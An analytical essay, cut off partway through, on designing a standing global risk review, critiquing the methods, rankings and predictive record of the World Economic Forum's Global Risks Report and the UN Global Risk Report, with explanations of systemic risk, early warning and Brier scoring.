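# Designing a standing global risk review: what existing risk assessments show about method, uncertainty, inclusion, accountability and early warning

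## What a standing global risk review is

A standing global risk review is an assessment of dangers to the whole world, repeated on a fixed cycle by a body with a continuing mandate. Several publications come near that description. The *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) is the 21st edition in an annual series from the World Economic Forum, the foundation that hosts the yearly Davos meeting of political and business leaders. The United Nations published its second report in September 2026, and insurers, consultancies, ministries and research institutes publish dozens more. Critics want a review that is open about its methods, rests on evidence, draws on many regions and kinds of knowledge, looks at systems instead of a list of dangers, and has someone answerable for its results. Some would also like it to warn when a particular crisis is close. One exercise may not be able to do both, because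 a considered judgement takes months and a warning may have to go out within hours.

### Risk, and how it spreads

*Understanding disaster risk*, a guide on the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) website PreventionWeb, defines disaster risk as the likelihood of death, injury or damage from a disaster in a given period. It traces that risk to a hazard meeting people and places that are exposed and vulnerable. The hazard is the process or activity that can do the harm, such as a flood or an epidemic. Exposure means the people, homes, factories and other things in its way. Vulnerability means the conditions that make them easy to harm, such as poverty or bad building. A flood in an empty valley carries hardly any risk, but the risk becomes large if a town is built there, even though the river hasn't changed. A review that names only hazards, such as "extreme weather" or "pandemic",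 therefore leaves out exposure and vulnerability, which are usually the parts governments can do most about.

Systemic risk is the potential for a failure in one part to spread until it breaks down a whole system or several systems. The term comes from finance, where the worry is that one failing bank will bring down others. In 2003 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, applied it to health, transport, the environment and telecommunications. PreventionWeb's *Systemic risk* quotes an example from Mark Howden, a climate scientist. Large bushfires in Australia cut off the electricity supply, which stopped the banking system, petrol distribution and the mobile phone network. People couldn't get at their money, and even drivers with fuel couldn't find out where the fires were or which roads were safe. An assessor who scored bushfires, power cuts and telecoms failures separately, however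 carefully, would have missed how they combined to trap people.

Howden's chain is a cascading risk, in which one failure sets off the next. PreventionWeb distinguishes it from compound risk, in which separate hazards coincide or follow one another and do more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone. In early 2022 heatwaves cut India's wheat yields by 10 to 15 per cent while the war in Ukraine disrupted exports from the Black Sea. The Indian government then banned most wheat exports to protect its own supply. Part of the disruption therefore spread through a policy decision, which an inventory of physical hazards would not have included.

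A polycrisis is a set of crises in several global systems that are causally entangled and together do more harm than they would separately. An earthquake and a bank failure in the same month are not a polycrisis if they are causally unrelated. In *Global polycrisis*, Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024) identify three ways crises can become entangled. A common stress, meaning a slow process that wears down resilience, can weaken several systems at once. A crisis in one system can trigger a crisis in the next. Or two systems in trouble can keep making each other worse.

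In the 2008 collection *Global catastrophic risks*, Bostrom and Ćirković use "global catastrophic risk" for a risk that could do serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. This definition depends on the size of the damage, not how it happens. An asteroid could do such damage by sheer force, while a payments failure might spread through several countries' banks without coming close to a catastrophe. Publishers of risk reports often use a lower threshold. In the World Economic Forum's *Overview of methodology* (2026), a global risk need only threaten a "significant proportion of global GDP, population or natural resources", so a deep recession would presumably qualify.

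### Polling, assessing, forecasting and warning

Publishers put the label "risk report" on at least four kinds of work. The most common is probably the perception survey, which asks respondents how likely, severe or near they think listed risks are. It produces a ranking, mostly for leaders in government and business, and mostly every year or two. One good reason to run these surveys, which the United Nations pointed out in its first *Global Risk Report*, is that perceptions help determine whether people will support a policy. But a ranking can change because people are paying more or less attention to a risk. On its page for the 2026 edition, the United Nations reports that the perceived importance of biological risks and new pandemics fell more than that of any other risk, and links the fall to the six years that have passed since Covid-19. That finding doesn't show whether a pandemic has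 become less likely. The same page carries a statement by the Secretary-General, António Guterres, that the report sets out "the evidence that must inform our choices", but the survey is evidence of what 1,300 people think about the risks.

Assessing evidence is slower work. UNDRR's *Disaster risk assessment* describes it as analysing potential hazards together with existing exposure and vulnerability, in words or in numbers. This includes judging how well present defences would cope. The result is an estimate of how large a risk is, with reasons that another specialist can check, and it is mainly useful to people who have to decide what to prepare for. Few organisations do this for the whole world on a regular schedule. RAND, an American research organisation, published a 237-page study of six threats in 2024, but the World Academy of Art and Science's *The Risk Landscape Chart*, a catalogue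 of risk reports and books, lists it as a one-off. The British defence ministry's *Global Strategic Trends* appears every three years.

A forecast is a claim that a specified event will happen by a specified date, normally with a probability attached. Insurers need forecasts to set premiums, and health ministries need them to decide on stockpiles. Forecasters revise their forecasts as news comes in, daily for the weather and perhaps quarterly for an economy. Forecasting is distinctive because everyone can check, once the date has passed, whether the event happened. Over many forecasts, one can then measure calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about ten of every hundred events given a 10 per cent chance should happen.

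Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026) reports that 36 per cent of UN respondents expected a large-scale war to affect a significant part of humanity within twelve months. This figure measures how many respondents expected war, not how likely war was. It could arise if a third of the respondents were certain of war and the rest certain of peace, or if nearly all of them thought war about as likely as not and a minority leaned towards yes. A government would want to act quite differently in these two cases, but it can't distinguish them from the percentage alone.

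Early warning means a timely signal that a particular harm is becoming likely, addressed to someone who can act on it. It has no fixed rhythm; months of silence may precede three messages in an afternoon. UNDRR's *Early warning system* (2017) lists four elements:

- knowledge of the risk, from data and assessments
- detection, monitoring, analysis and forecasting of the hazard
- an authoritative, timely and actionable warning from an official source
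- people who are prepared to respond when the warning comes

Forecasting is only part of one of the four elements, and UNDRR adds that a failure in any of them could cause the whole system to fail. Even an excellent forecast is of little use if it doesn't reach anyone with a plan. The best-developed systems deal with physical hazards. PreventionWeb's *Early warning* describes a UN-backed initiative, Early Warnings for All, that aims to protect everyone from hazardous weather, water and climate events by the end of 2027.

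By that standard, some claims for risk reports look generous. Saadia Zahidi, the World Economic Forum's managing director, says in *Turbulence ahead* (2026), an article from IIRSM, a professional body for risk and safety managers, that the Forum's report "offers an early warning system". The Forum stopped collecting survey answers for the 2026 edition on 22 September 2025 and published it 114 days later, on 14 January 2026. Zahidi's claim is defensible if "early" means years ahead, since the survey looks as far as 2036 and a four-month delay hardly matters for a harm ten years away. But such a signal doesn't tell any particular official that it is time to act, which is most of what "warning" means.

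### Who publishes, and since when

The World Academy of Art and Science, an international network of scholars, lists 37 reports and 11 books in its chart and briefly notes the method and frequency of each. Eleven of the 37 reports rest wholly or partly on a survey or poll. The French insurer AXA questioned 3,595 experts and 23,000 members of the public in 2025, while the consultancy AlixPartners questions executives. Other publishers rely on their own staff. Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, ranks the year's dangers by in-house judgement every January, and the asset manager BlackRock combines its analysts' views with data mining and updates monthly. A few use other methods. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed 92 experts by the Delphi method, in which panellists answer in rounds and see one another's answers in between. The German-based *WorldRiskReport* ranks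 193 countries each year by multiplying exposure by vulnerability, and the Philippines ranked first in 2024.

With methods this different, the rankings were unlikely to agree. For 2026 the Forum's respondents put geoeconomic confrontation first, and Eurasia Group chose "US political revolution". AXA's respondents had put climate change first a few months earlier. The World Academy attributes much of the divergence to mandate, since financial firms look at portfolios, insurers at liabilities and intelligence services at security. The chart leaves out the UN report, counts two editions of several series, and lists "900+" respondents for the Forum's 2026 survey, where the Forum reports over 1,300. Even with these flaws, it clearly shows that the yearly reports are mostly polls or the house view of a firm or agency, while the studies that argue from evidence at length mostly come out once or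 at irregular intervals. *WorldRiskReport* and the British ministry's series are exceptions, but a standing review that assessed evidence would still fill a gap.

Most of these series are young. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has used its Doomsday Clock to dramatise global danger since 1947, and the British series began in 2003, but of the twelve series for which the World Academy gives a starting year, ten began after 2006, when the Forum published its first report. The 2008 financial crisis then got people outside banking interested in systemic risk. Eurasia Group's annual list followed in 2011, Swiss Re's emerging-risk report in 2013 and AXA's survey in 2014. In 2021, the pandemic's second year, Guterres suggested a UN report in *Our Common Agenda*, his programme for reforming international cooperation. The first UN report used data from a 2024 survey. The second came out on 15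 September 2026, and most outlets, including Xinhua in *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026), put the jump in fear of war in their headlines.

The UN team drew up the 28 risks in its first survey partly by reviewing more than 40 existing risk reports. This was a sensible way to begin, but it makes agreement between reports weaker evidence than it seems. In *What three major risk reports tell us about the world's risk landscape*, Hey compared the UN and Forum reports with the World Risk Poll, a survey of the general public by her employer, the Lloyd's Register Foundation. She read their overlap on climate and pollution as a sign of growing global consensus. She may well be right about climate, but where publishers borrow from one another's lists, some of the agreement comes from the lists themselves and not from respondents' answers.

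### Six questions for any review

A reader can put the same six questions to each of these publications, and to any proposal for a better one.

1. **Are its methods and data open?** Readers of AXA's *Risk Radar* (2026) can filter the survey's raw data by place and type of respondent, and the online explorer for the United Nations' *UN Global Risk Report 2024* (2024) plots each risk's importance against the world's unpreparedness for it. That helps an outsider re-sort the answers. Checking them also requires knowing how the publisher picked the respondents and the risks.

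2. **Do its claims rest on evidence that could show them wrong?** The claim that a large war will begin before a stated date can fail. The claim that respondents rank war first can fail only if somebody miscounted.

3. **Whose knowledge counts?** The public in Hey's comparison brought up road safety and mental health, which expert-led reports often neglect. Scientists polled for the *Global Risks Perceptions Report 2021* (2021) wanted inequality treated as a risk of its own. Whoever writes the list decides what everybody else can vote for.

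4. **Does it treat systems or a list?** Howden's fires make a fair test: would a reader have learned beforehand that the cash machines, the petrol supply and the phones all hung on the same electricity? Asking respondents which risks they think are connected is a start, though it yields opinions about links and leaves the mechanism unexplained.

5. **Who must answer for it?** This covers both the risk and the review. Stefan Hochrainer-Stigler of IIASA, an international systems-research institute in Austria, says that research, practice and policy have all failed to identify "risk agency", roughly, who is in a position to act on a systemic risk. As for the review, the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that its views belong to the authors and that the foundation doesn't necessarily endorse them. For a collection of expert essays that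 is normal. It would be an odd notice to find on a review that governments were supposed to act on.

6. **Is it in time to act on?** The answer depends on who is acting. The UN closed its 2026 survey on 24 April and published nearly five months later, which does no harm to an engineer planning a sea wall. A finance ministry facing a bank run could do nothing with it.

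## The World Economic Forum's Global Risks Report and its record

The World Economic Forum first ranked the world's risks in 2007, so its report now has a record that outsiders can examine. That record is hard to judge because the Forum has often asked respondents how bad various risks would be, or which looks most pressing, and no later event clearly proves such answers right or wrong.

### How the Forum made the 2026 edition

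The World Economic Forum recruits respondents from its own network of executives, academics, officials and campaigners. Between 12 August and 22 September 2025 it received 1,564 responses and kept 1,302, according to its appendix on method. It discarded responses from people who spent less than two minutes on the survey, answered only the questions about themselves, or seemed to have answered twice. Of the remaining respondents, 38 per cent worked in business and 24 per cent in academia. More than half lived in Europe or North America, and 5.6 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa. Every response counts equally, so the worldwide ranking leans towards the views of Western professionals.

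The headline list for 2026 comes from a single vote in which each respondent picks the one risk, out of 33, that they think most likely to cause a serious worldwide crisis during the year. A risk that every respondent considered the second most likely would therefore get no votes and finish last. Geoeconomic confrontation, the use of sanctions, tariffs and similar tools against rivals, came first with 18 per cent, or about 234 people. State-based armed conflict followed with 14 per cent. Based on the percentages in the World Economic Forum's full report, sixteen of the 33 risks got fewer than twenty votes each, so a handful of people could reorder the lower half of the list.

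The lists for the next two and ten years come from a different question. Respondents give each risk a severity score from 1 to 7 for each period, and the Forum averages the scores and sorts the risks from highest to lowest. Some 1,105 people scored at least one risk. (In its short overview the World Economic Forum describes severity ratings over one, two and ten years, but the appendix makes clear that the one-year list is the vote.)

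It isn't clear what the severity scores measure. Respondents rate the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk. One may score the damage a nuclear attack would do if it happened, while another gives a lower score because they don't expect one. Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons or hazards came 28th on the two-year list, seven places below inflation. The category includes lesser accidents, but hardly anyone can believe that inflation would do more harm than a nuclear war. Respondents probably factored likelihood into their scores, so nobody can separate how bad they thought a risk was from how probable they thought it was.

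To map the links between risks, the Forum shows each respondent ten risks drawn at random and asks them to name up to five others that each would be likely to trigger. About 280 of the 934 respondents saw each risk. The Forum leaves out any link that fewer than a quarter of respondents identified, and it sizes each risk on the map by the number of connections people made to and from it. Inequality was the most connected risk for the second year running. The cut-off keeps the map readable, but it excludes links that only a few specialists know about. If thirty power engineers knew that a certain failure would take down the payments system, and no other respondent had thought of it, the map wouldn't show that link.

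The Forum also runs a separate poll of business leaders, the Executive Opinion Survey. Between March and June 2025, more than 11,000 executives in 116 economies, an average of about 95 per economy, were given a list of 34 risks and chose the five most likely to threaten their own country within two years. The national results look quite unlike the global list. Economic downturn ranked first in Australia, Brazil and Canada, but 11th on the main survey's two-year list. Crime ranked first in Chile, and the adverse outcomes of artificial intelligence ranked first in Germany. For groups of countries, such as the G20, the Forum averages the national ranks, so a small country's executives count for as much as a large one's.

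The report also contains long thematic chapters, which the Forum's staff wrote with the help of 161 contributors. The staff consulted them in private interviews and workshops from May to November 2025, starting three months before the survey opened. The appendix describes fairly well how the rankings were produced, but it has no comparable account of how the chapters were written.

### What moves a rank

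News is the most visible influence on the rankings. Geoeconomic confrontation rose eight places to first on the two-year list after what the World Economic Forum calls a year of heightened uncertainty over trade policy. Respondents already knew about the danger, having ranked it ninth for the coming decade in the 2022 and 2023 editions, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026). They now rank it only 19th for the next ten years, and it is the only risk on the list that they expect to become less severe.

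| Risk | Two-year rank, 2025 edition | Two-year rank, 2026 edition | Ten-year rank, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoeconomic confrontation | 9 | 1 | 19 |
| Extreme weather events | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Economic downturn | 19 | 11 | 24 |
| Asset bubble burst | 25 | 18 | 27 |
| Inflation | 29 | 21 | 31 |
| Critical change to Earth systems | 17 | 24 | 3 |
| Biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse | 21 | 26 | 2 |
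| Adverse outcomes of AI | 31 | 30 | 5 |

Biodiversity loss fell five places on the two-year list but stayed second on the ten-year one. The World Economic Forum reports that respondents gave all the environmental risks lower two-year severity scores than the previous year's respondents had, so biodiversity loss didn't fall only because other risks overtook it. The lower scores probably reflect attention shifting to tariffs and wars rather than ecosystems becoming safer.

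Some of the movement may be little more than noise. All 33 averages fall between about 2.5 and 6 on the Forum's chart, so the typical gap between neighbouring risks can't be much more than a tenth of a point. A slight change in respondents' mood, or in who replies, can move a risk past several others. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025), crime and illicit economic activity rose 16 places on the ten-year list, to 15th. A year later it fell 14 places, to 29th. It's hard to think of anything in the ten-year outlook for crime that could justify both moves. The 2026 appendix gives no margins of error, so readers can't tell which changes to ignore.

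The Forum also changes its list of risks between editions. The list had 50 risks in 2013, 37 in 2022 and 33 in 2026. The Forum added "online harms" for the 2025 edition, and for 2026 it renamed "cyber espionage and warfare" as "cyber insecurity", which surely covers more. Such changes are sensible, but they make ranks harder to compare across editions, because 20th among 50 risks is not equivalent to 20th among 33.

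The results also depend on who answers. The *Global Risks Perceptions Report 2021* put similar questions to scientists, who systematically rated both the likelihood and the impact of global risks higher than business respondents did. In the Forum's 2026 survey, younger respondents worried more about misinformation than about geoeconomic confrontation, but only 11 per cent of the sample was under 30, so their answers had little effect on the overall results.

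### When the Forum asked about likelihood

The rankings can be judged as predictions only for years in which the Forum asked how likely the risks were. The Forum published no ranking in 2006. From 2007 it published a yearly top five for likelihood and another for impact, according to the World Economic Forum's *9 years of the Global Risks report* (2015). *Global risks, the macroeconomy, and asset prices*, a study that uses the series as economic data, reproduces both sets of top fives up to 2019, and the World Economic Forum's *Top risks are environmental* (2020) still refers to likelihood.

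The Forum then rebuilt the survey. Respondents for the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2022* (2022) chose the nine risks that could do the most damage over ten years and ranked them, with nine points for first place, eight for second, and so on. They also said when each risk would become a critical threat: within two years, in two to five, or in five to ten. These answers come close to forecasts, but respondents could indicate that a risk would probably not become critical only by leaving it out. The survey had no question in any of its six sections about how likely a risk was. The word "likely" returns in the 2026 edition's vote, but respondents choose only the most likely risk and do not estimate how likely any risk is.

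Even when the Forum asked experts to rate likelihood, it didn't collect probabilities. In 2013 experts rated the chance of each risk materialising within ten years on a scale from 1 to 5, with half points allowed. *Failure dynamics of the global risk network* (2013) needed probabilities to simulate how one risk sets off another, so it treated each half point as a step of one eighth, which makes a score of 3 an even chance. The paper acknowledges that the survey didn't state this explicitly. An expert who circled 3 may have meant "about 50 per cent", or just "middling". Unlike today's appendix, the 2013 data supplied by the Forum included the standard deviation of the ratings for every risk, which showed how far the experts disagreed.

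The 2007 and 2020 editions show why the Forum's old ratings are poor evidence for or against its foresight. In 2007, the year the financial crisis began, a collapse in asset prices topped the list of risks by impact, but that ranking measured only how much harm a collapse would do. Pandemics were fourth on the same list, fell to fifth in 2008 and dropped out of the top five in 2009, the year of the swine flu pandemic. In January 2020, with Covid-19 already spreading in China, the top three risks were extreme weather, the failure of climate policy and the loss of biodiversity. Emilio Granados Franco, the lead author, suggested that year's respondents might have a blind spot about economics. Critics could fairly say that the 2020 edition missed the pandemic, though the Forum could fairly reply that its respondents had never said one wouldn't happen.

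### An audit of nineteen editions

*Multi-decadal analysis of major global risk assessments reveals consistent biases* is a more systematic attempt to check the series. It is a preprint, posted before formal peer review. Its title also reports "low predictive capacity". The researchers examined the 2006 to 2024 editions using text analysis, systematic screening, and "back- and forecasting", which included comparing the likelihoods in the reports with shocks that had occurred.

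They found that the language had shifted towards a technical, expert-driven account that presents global risks as problems for regulators rather than openings for deep change in how societies work. How much this matters depends on the reader's politics. Someone who thinks better regulation is the right answer to most global risks will think the report has matured. Either way, the finding shows that the chapters express a view about remedies as well as describing dangers.

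The researchers also found that the chapters give more weight to economic matters than the survey answers do, and less to environmental and social ones. The 2026 edition, published after the period they studied, partly fits this pattern. Half of the top ten risks in its ten-year ranking are environmental, yet none of its six thematic chapters is mainly about the environment, though the one on infrastructure covers extreme weather. Another chapter is about quantum technology, which belongs to a risk category that respondents ranked last over the two-year horizon and 25th over the ten-year one. The tilt isn't uniform, since the 2025 edition had a long chapter on pollution.

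Calling this an overemphasis on economics assumes that the survey gives economic risks the right weight. At a Davos session reported in *How have the world's risks changed in the past 20 years* (Shine and Atkinson, 2025), Samir Saran, who heads an Indian think tank, saw a "slightly optimistic skew" in how respondents had treated economic risks over two decades. If he is right, chapters that dwell on economics may be correcting for that skew. The preprint also finds that the survey's ratings match events poorly, which is another reason not to treat the survey as the standard.

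The last finding is the most serious, that the reports' likelihoods consistently fail to match historical shocks across most categories of risk. The researchers warn that reading the reports uncritically could make global risks worse. They recommend ways to use the reports, and to recalibrate them so that they better represent interacting risks.

### Can ratings be checked against shocks?

Comparing the Forum's ratings with the record of shocks from 2006 to 2024 calls for caution. The Forum ranked nothing in 2006 and dropped its likelihood ratings in the 2022 overhaul, so the comparison needs some substitute for likelihood at both ends. Severity would be a poor substitute because it does not measure frequency. A rare catastrophe should score high for severity and seldom appear in a record of shocks, so a high score with few recorded shocks would not mean the rating was wrong.

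The ten-year horizon also makes the ratings hard to check. A 2013 rating covered the decade to 2023, so by 2024 the full period had passed only for editions up to 2014. For later editions, a shock that had not yet occurred could still occur within the ten years.

Whether the Forum's record looks good or bad could also depend on what counts as a shock. The Forum defines its risks as global, but *Supervised Learning of the Global Risk Network Activation from Media Event Reports* (2019), which traced the same risks through news reports, found that most of the events were local and had regional effects. Extreme weather happens constantly if every damaging flood counts, but it may hardly have happened at all if a flood must harm a significant share of the world's people or output.

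A high threshold leaves very few events to learn from. Suppose a certain kind of global crisis occurs exactly once in fifteen years. The probability of that is about 37 per cent if the true chance was 5 per cent a year, and about 34 per cent if it was 10 per cent. The record is therefore barely any help in choosing between the two estimates, even though one is double the other. And if governments act on a warning and prevent the crisis, the warning will look like a mistake in the record.

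None of this shows that the ratings were accurate. If the kinds of risk that respondents rated as more likely consistently failed to produce more shocks than the others, that would still be evidence against the ratings. It would justify saying that the ratings don't correspond to the frequency of recorded shocks. "Low predictive capacity" is a stronger claim, and the survey's questions were probably too vague to support either that claim or its opposite.

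### What the Forum claims for itself

The Forum's first defence is that it doesn't make forecasts. In the preface to the 2026 edition, Zahidi writes that the report "does not offer predictions" and instead offers a range of possible futures. This defence would be sufficient if the Forum applied it consistently, but its own overview of method describes a section that asked respondents "to predict the evolution of key aspects" of the risk landscape, and Zahidi has also called the report an early warning system. If the Forum promotes the report's foresight, it can't reasonably refuse to be judged on that foresight.

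The retrospective in the 2025 edition has the same problem. For each current risk, the World Economic Forum calculated the average of its ten-year ranking over twenty years and the standard deviation, which measures how much the ranking varied. Environmental risks had climbed furthest. Biodiversity loss rose from 37th in 2009 to second in 2025, and extreme weather has stayed in the top six since 2014. Most economic risks ranked below average, apart from debt and asset bubbles. Technological risks were among the most volatile, which the Forum takes as a sign that they may produce surprises.

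This is a good history of what the Forum's respondents worried about, but it only briefly compares those worries with what happened. The Forum says that heightened concern about armed conflict has "unfortunately been validated" by the wars in Ukraine, the Middle East and Sudan. It doesn't list the worries that came to nothing or the crises that respondents had ranked low. Without that information, almost any long list of dangers will eventually appear to have predicted events.

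In the retrospective, respondents also seem to follow events more than they anticipate them. Asset bubbles ranked among the top long-term risks during the financial crisis and just after it, then fell in the rankings as the economy recovered. The Forum suggests that armed conflict rose from 24th to seventh in 2010–2011 partly because the Syrian war began in March 2011. If those years refer to editions, the war can't have contributed to the rise, since the 2011 edition came out that January. At the Davos session, Bronwen Maddox, director of the think tank Chatham House, said nuclear proliferation was a danger that people had stopped paying attention to because much of the world had forgotten what the weapons do.

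### The Cascade Institute on the 2024 edition

Some critics focus more on the Forum's account of how crises happen than on its accuracy. In *Are we doing any better*, Lawrence and Homer-Dixon discussed the 2024 edition from the standpoint of the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre that studies polycrisis. Lawrence credited the edition with introducing four "structural forces", such as climate change and ageing populations, that resemble the slow stresses in the institute's own model. He also welcomed the addition of climate tipping points to the list of risks, and of arrows to the map of links to show which risk was supposed to cause which. But he pointed out a basic error. The Forum had called a spiral of job cuts and falling spending a "negative" feedback loop, when a loop that reinforces itself is positive, even if its effects are harmful.

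Homer-Dixon was harsher, though he said he was going by a quick scan. He thought the question behind one of the charts was based on the assumption that each crisis has a single cause. The Forum's method for building its 2026 map gives this worry some support. Respondents consider one risk at a time and name what it would trigger, so they can't record that a drought and an export ban together would cause a famine that neither would cause alone.

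He also noticed that interstate war ranked fifth on the two-year horizon but was missing from the ten-year top ten, even though nearly two-thirds of respondents expected a turbulent or stormy decade, which would presumably include wars. This is partly because rankings are relative. In the 2026 edition, armed conflict falls from fifth to 12th between the two horizons, yet geoeconomic confrontation is the only risk that respondents expect to become less severe. Armed conflict falls because other risks worsen faster. A reader who sees only the top ten would mistake this for optimism about war.

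He called the absence of a food crisis from the list "a huge lacuna", though the list for the Forum's 2025 poll of executives does include "natural resource shortages (food, water)". *Global risks, the macroeconomy, and asset prices* shows that food shortage crises had their own entry in 2012 and ranked third by impact. The 2025 entry also mentions only shortages, and people can go hungry without one if prices rise or a government stops exports, as India did with wheat in 2022. Respondents can't rank a food crisis highly if the list gives them no clear way to choose it.

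### What a claim that can be scored looks like

A forecast that others can score needs an event, a deadline, a probability and someone to decide whether the event happened. "Geoeconomic confrontation is the top risk" has none of these. A forecast that could be scored is "There is a 10 per cent chance that the International Monetary Fund will report a fall in world output for 2028", because the Fund's own figures would settle it. The Forum could ask its respondents a few questions of this kind and still keep the ranking.

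The usual way to mark these forecasts is the Brier score. Take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, square the result, and average over all the forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Suppose a forecaster gives three events chances of 10, 40 and 80 per cent, and the last two happen. The errors are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2. Squaring and averaging these gives a score of (0.01 + 0.36 + 0.04)/3 = 0.137. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who says 50 per cent every time scores 0.25 whatever happens.

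Squaring the errors gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If a forecaster believes an event has a 30 per cent chance and says so, her expected score, where lower is better, is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. It rises to 0.25 if she hedges at 50 per cent and to 0.30 if she says zero. People who give severity scores have no such incentive, because nobody will ever check those scores against what happens.

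A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still not help anyone tell a dangerous year from a quiet one. If a certain crisis happens in one year out of ten, a forecaster who says 10 per cent every year will be in this position. Their Brier score will look poor only when compared with the score of someone who can tell the years apart.

Even the Brier score is nearly useless for the rarest catastrophes. If a hundred events each have a 1 per cent chance of happening and one of them happens, a forecaster who said 1 per cent every time scores 0.0099, while one who said that none of them could happen scores 0.0100. The scores are almost identical, although the second forecaster's advice might be disastrous. Researchers therefore tend to test people on nearer and more common events, and hope that those who forecast these well will also be good at forecasting rare catastrophes.

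The Forecasting Research Institute scored the near-term forecasts from its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest about global catastrophes. A good score on questions about the next few years is some evidence of skill, but it can't establish that the same person is right about the rest of the century.

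## The United Nations Global Risk Report

The United Nations ran its first global risk survey in 2024 and its second in 2026. The UN asked respondents how likely each risk was and, separately, how severe, whereas the World Economic Forum's respondents have to give a single score covering both. It also asked how well international institutions could cope. These are improvements, though the UN lost some of the benefit in how it combined and published the answers.

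### From a proposal to two reports

Secretary-General Guterres proposed the report in *Our Common Agenda*, and his executive office produced it. The United Nations credits the work to a planning unit there, which had help from UNDRR, the UN Futures Lab and universities in Singapore and Denver. Finland, Germany, Norway, Portugal and Singapore contributed money.

The first survey ran from February to May 2024, but the report didn't come out until July 2025, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN policy on sustainable development. Guterres admitted in the preface that "circumstances have shifted" in the meantime. The second survey opened on 19 February 2026, and the report came out less than five months after it closed, compared with about fourteen months for the first.

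The Global Risk Report's mandate looks weak for a publication that is meant to recur. In the first edition, the UN names only Guterres's own proposal as the basis for the report, and he promised only one more edition. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will probably decide whether to produce a third.

### How the UN chose 28 risks

The team reviewed existing reports and identified over 100 risks, which it sorted into societal, technological, economic, environmental and political groups. The Pardee Center for International Futures at the University of Denver then defined each risk, reviewed the research on it, estimated how likely it was to occur by 2050 and analysed its potential effects. More than 20 specialists from across the UN system reviewed the resulting shortlist. Two committees of senior UN officials approved the final 28 risks.

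The Pardee Center's work is the part of the exercise closest to an assessment of evidence. The UN used it to pick risks with a "non-negligible" chance of occurring but did not include the estimates in the report.

Some of the 28 risks are physical hazards, while others are policies or conditions. "Climate change inaction", for example, is a failure to act, and 70 per cent of respondents in 2024 thought it was already doing significant harm to a large part of humanity. "Geopolitical tensions" covers "alterations in power dynamics, alliances, and strategic interests", at least some of which probably occur in every decade. "Large-scale war" can take place inside a single country. "Biorisks" include natural outbreaks of disease, so they overlap heavily with "new pandemic". Food crises have no entry of their own, a gap that Homer-Dixon also complained about in the Forum's list.

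### What respondents rated

Respondents gave each risk two scores from 1 to 7, one for the likelihood that it would harm a large part of humanity by 2050 and one for how severe the effects would be if it occurred. Someone who thinks nuclear war unlikely can therefore still give it a 7 for severity.

The UN then combined the two scores, each out of 7, into a single measure of "importance". In 2024 this ranged from 23.4 for space-based events, such as solar storms and asteroid impacts, to 37.2 for climate inaction. The UN doesn't give the formula in its annex, but it presumably multiplied the two scores, for a maximum of 49, because adding them could give at most 14.

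Multiplying severity by likelihood loses much of the information gained by asking about them separately. Weapons of mass destruction scored 31.1, which could mean a severity of 6.9 and a likelihood of 4.5, or about 5.6 for each. These would be quite different opinions, but the report doesn't include the separate averages, so readers can't tell which it was.

Multiplying likelihood by severity also understates the worst catastrophes. Severity is rated from 1 ("no impact at all") to 7 ("extremely severe"), so a disaster that killed a billion people could count for at most seven times as much as an equally likely event that did nothing. An extremely unlikely event with extremely severe effects scores 1 × 7 = 7, the same as an extremely likely event with no effects. Nobody would seriously give the second pair of ratings, but the example shows how little weight the formula can give to a rare disaster,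 however bad.

Respondents also estimated when each risk would do significant harm to a large part of humanity. They could choose "currently occurring", one to seven years, eight to 15 years, 16 to 25 years, or after 2050. These answers produce a separate ranking by imminence.

For the remaining questions, each respondent considered five risks drawn at random. For each risk, they named the other risk most likely to cause it, one that would make it worse, and one that would follow from it. They also rated, again from 1 to 7, how well multilateral institutions could spot the risk in advance, reduce its likelihood and limit the damage.

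Each respondent rated the world's preparedness for five risks, so at most about 200 people rated any one risk. The averages ranged only from 3.6 to 4.8, and 17 of the 28 fell between 4.0 and 4.4, so the order in the middle of the table doesn't mean much. The survey shows more clearly that respondents thought institutions were better at identifying risks (4.7 on average) than at reducing or mitigating them (4.1 for both). Hürriyet Daily News reports that the 2026 respondents took much the same view.

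The UN used these scores to identify eleven "global vulnerabilities", meaning risks that respondents considered important and thought institutions were poorly prepared for. Large-scale war was not on the 2024 list, although it scored slightly higher on importance than biorisks, which were, and both scored 4.3 on preparedness after rounding. The UN shows the cut-off as a shaded area on a chart but doesn't explain where the edge lies. A government using the list to set priorities could not have told from it how narrowly war had missed inclusion.

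### Four stories about cooperation

The first report ends with four scenarios for the years up to 2050. In the worst, governments abandon their climate commitments, major ice shelves collapse and several small island states become uninhabitable. In the second, a convincing fake video of a country preparing for war against an ally weakens an already slow international system. In the third, governments share vaccines and contain a new pandemic. In the best, they repair a worldwide cybersecurity failure within hours.

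The UN wanted these stories to show what difference cooperation makes, but they differ in their main danger as well as in their level of cooperation. A reader can't tell whether the world in the fourth story does better because governments work together or because computer networks are easier to repair than ice shelves. Telling the story of one pandemic twice, once with weak cooperation and once with strong, would have made the comparison fairer.

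The team also ran the scenarios through the University of Denver's International Futures model, which covers 188 countries. The team had to assume which variables each scenario would affect, and by how much. The model could trace the consequences of those assumptions, but it couldn't show that cooperation would have the assumed effects. The report includes only shortened versions of the scenarios, without the modelling results.

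### Who answered

The UN received 1,786 responses to the first survey and kept 1,111. It removed 511 because respondents had completed less than 53 per cent of the main questions, 144 for lack of consent, and 20 as duplicates or because it couldn't classify the respondent.

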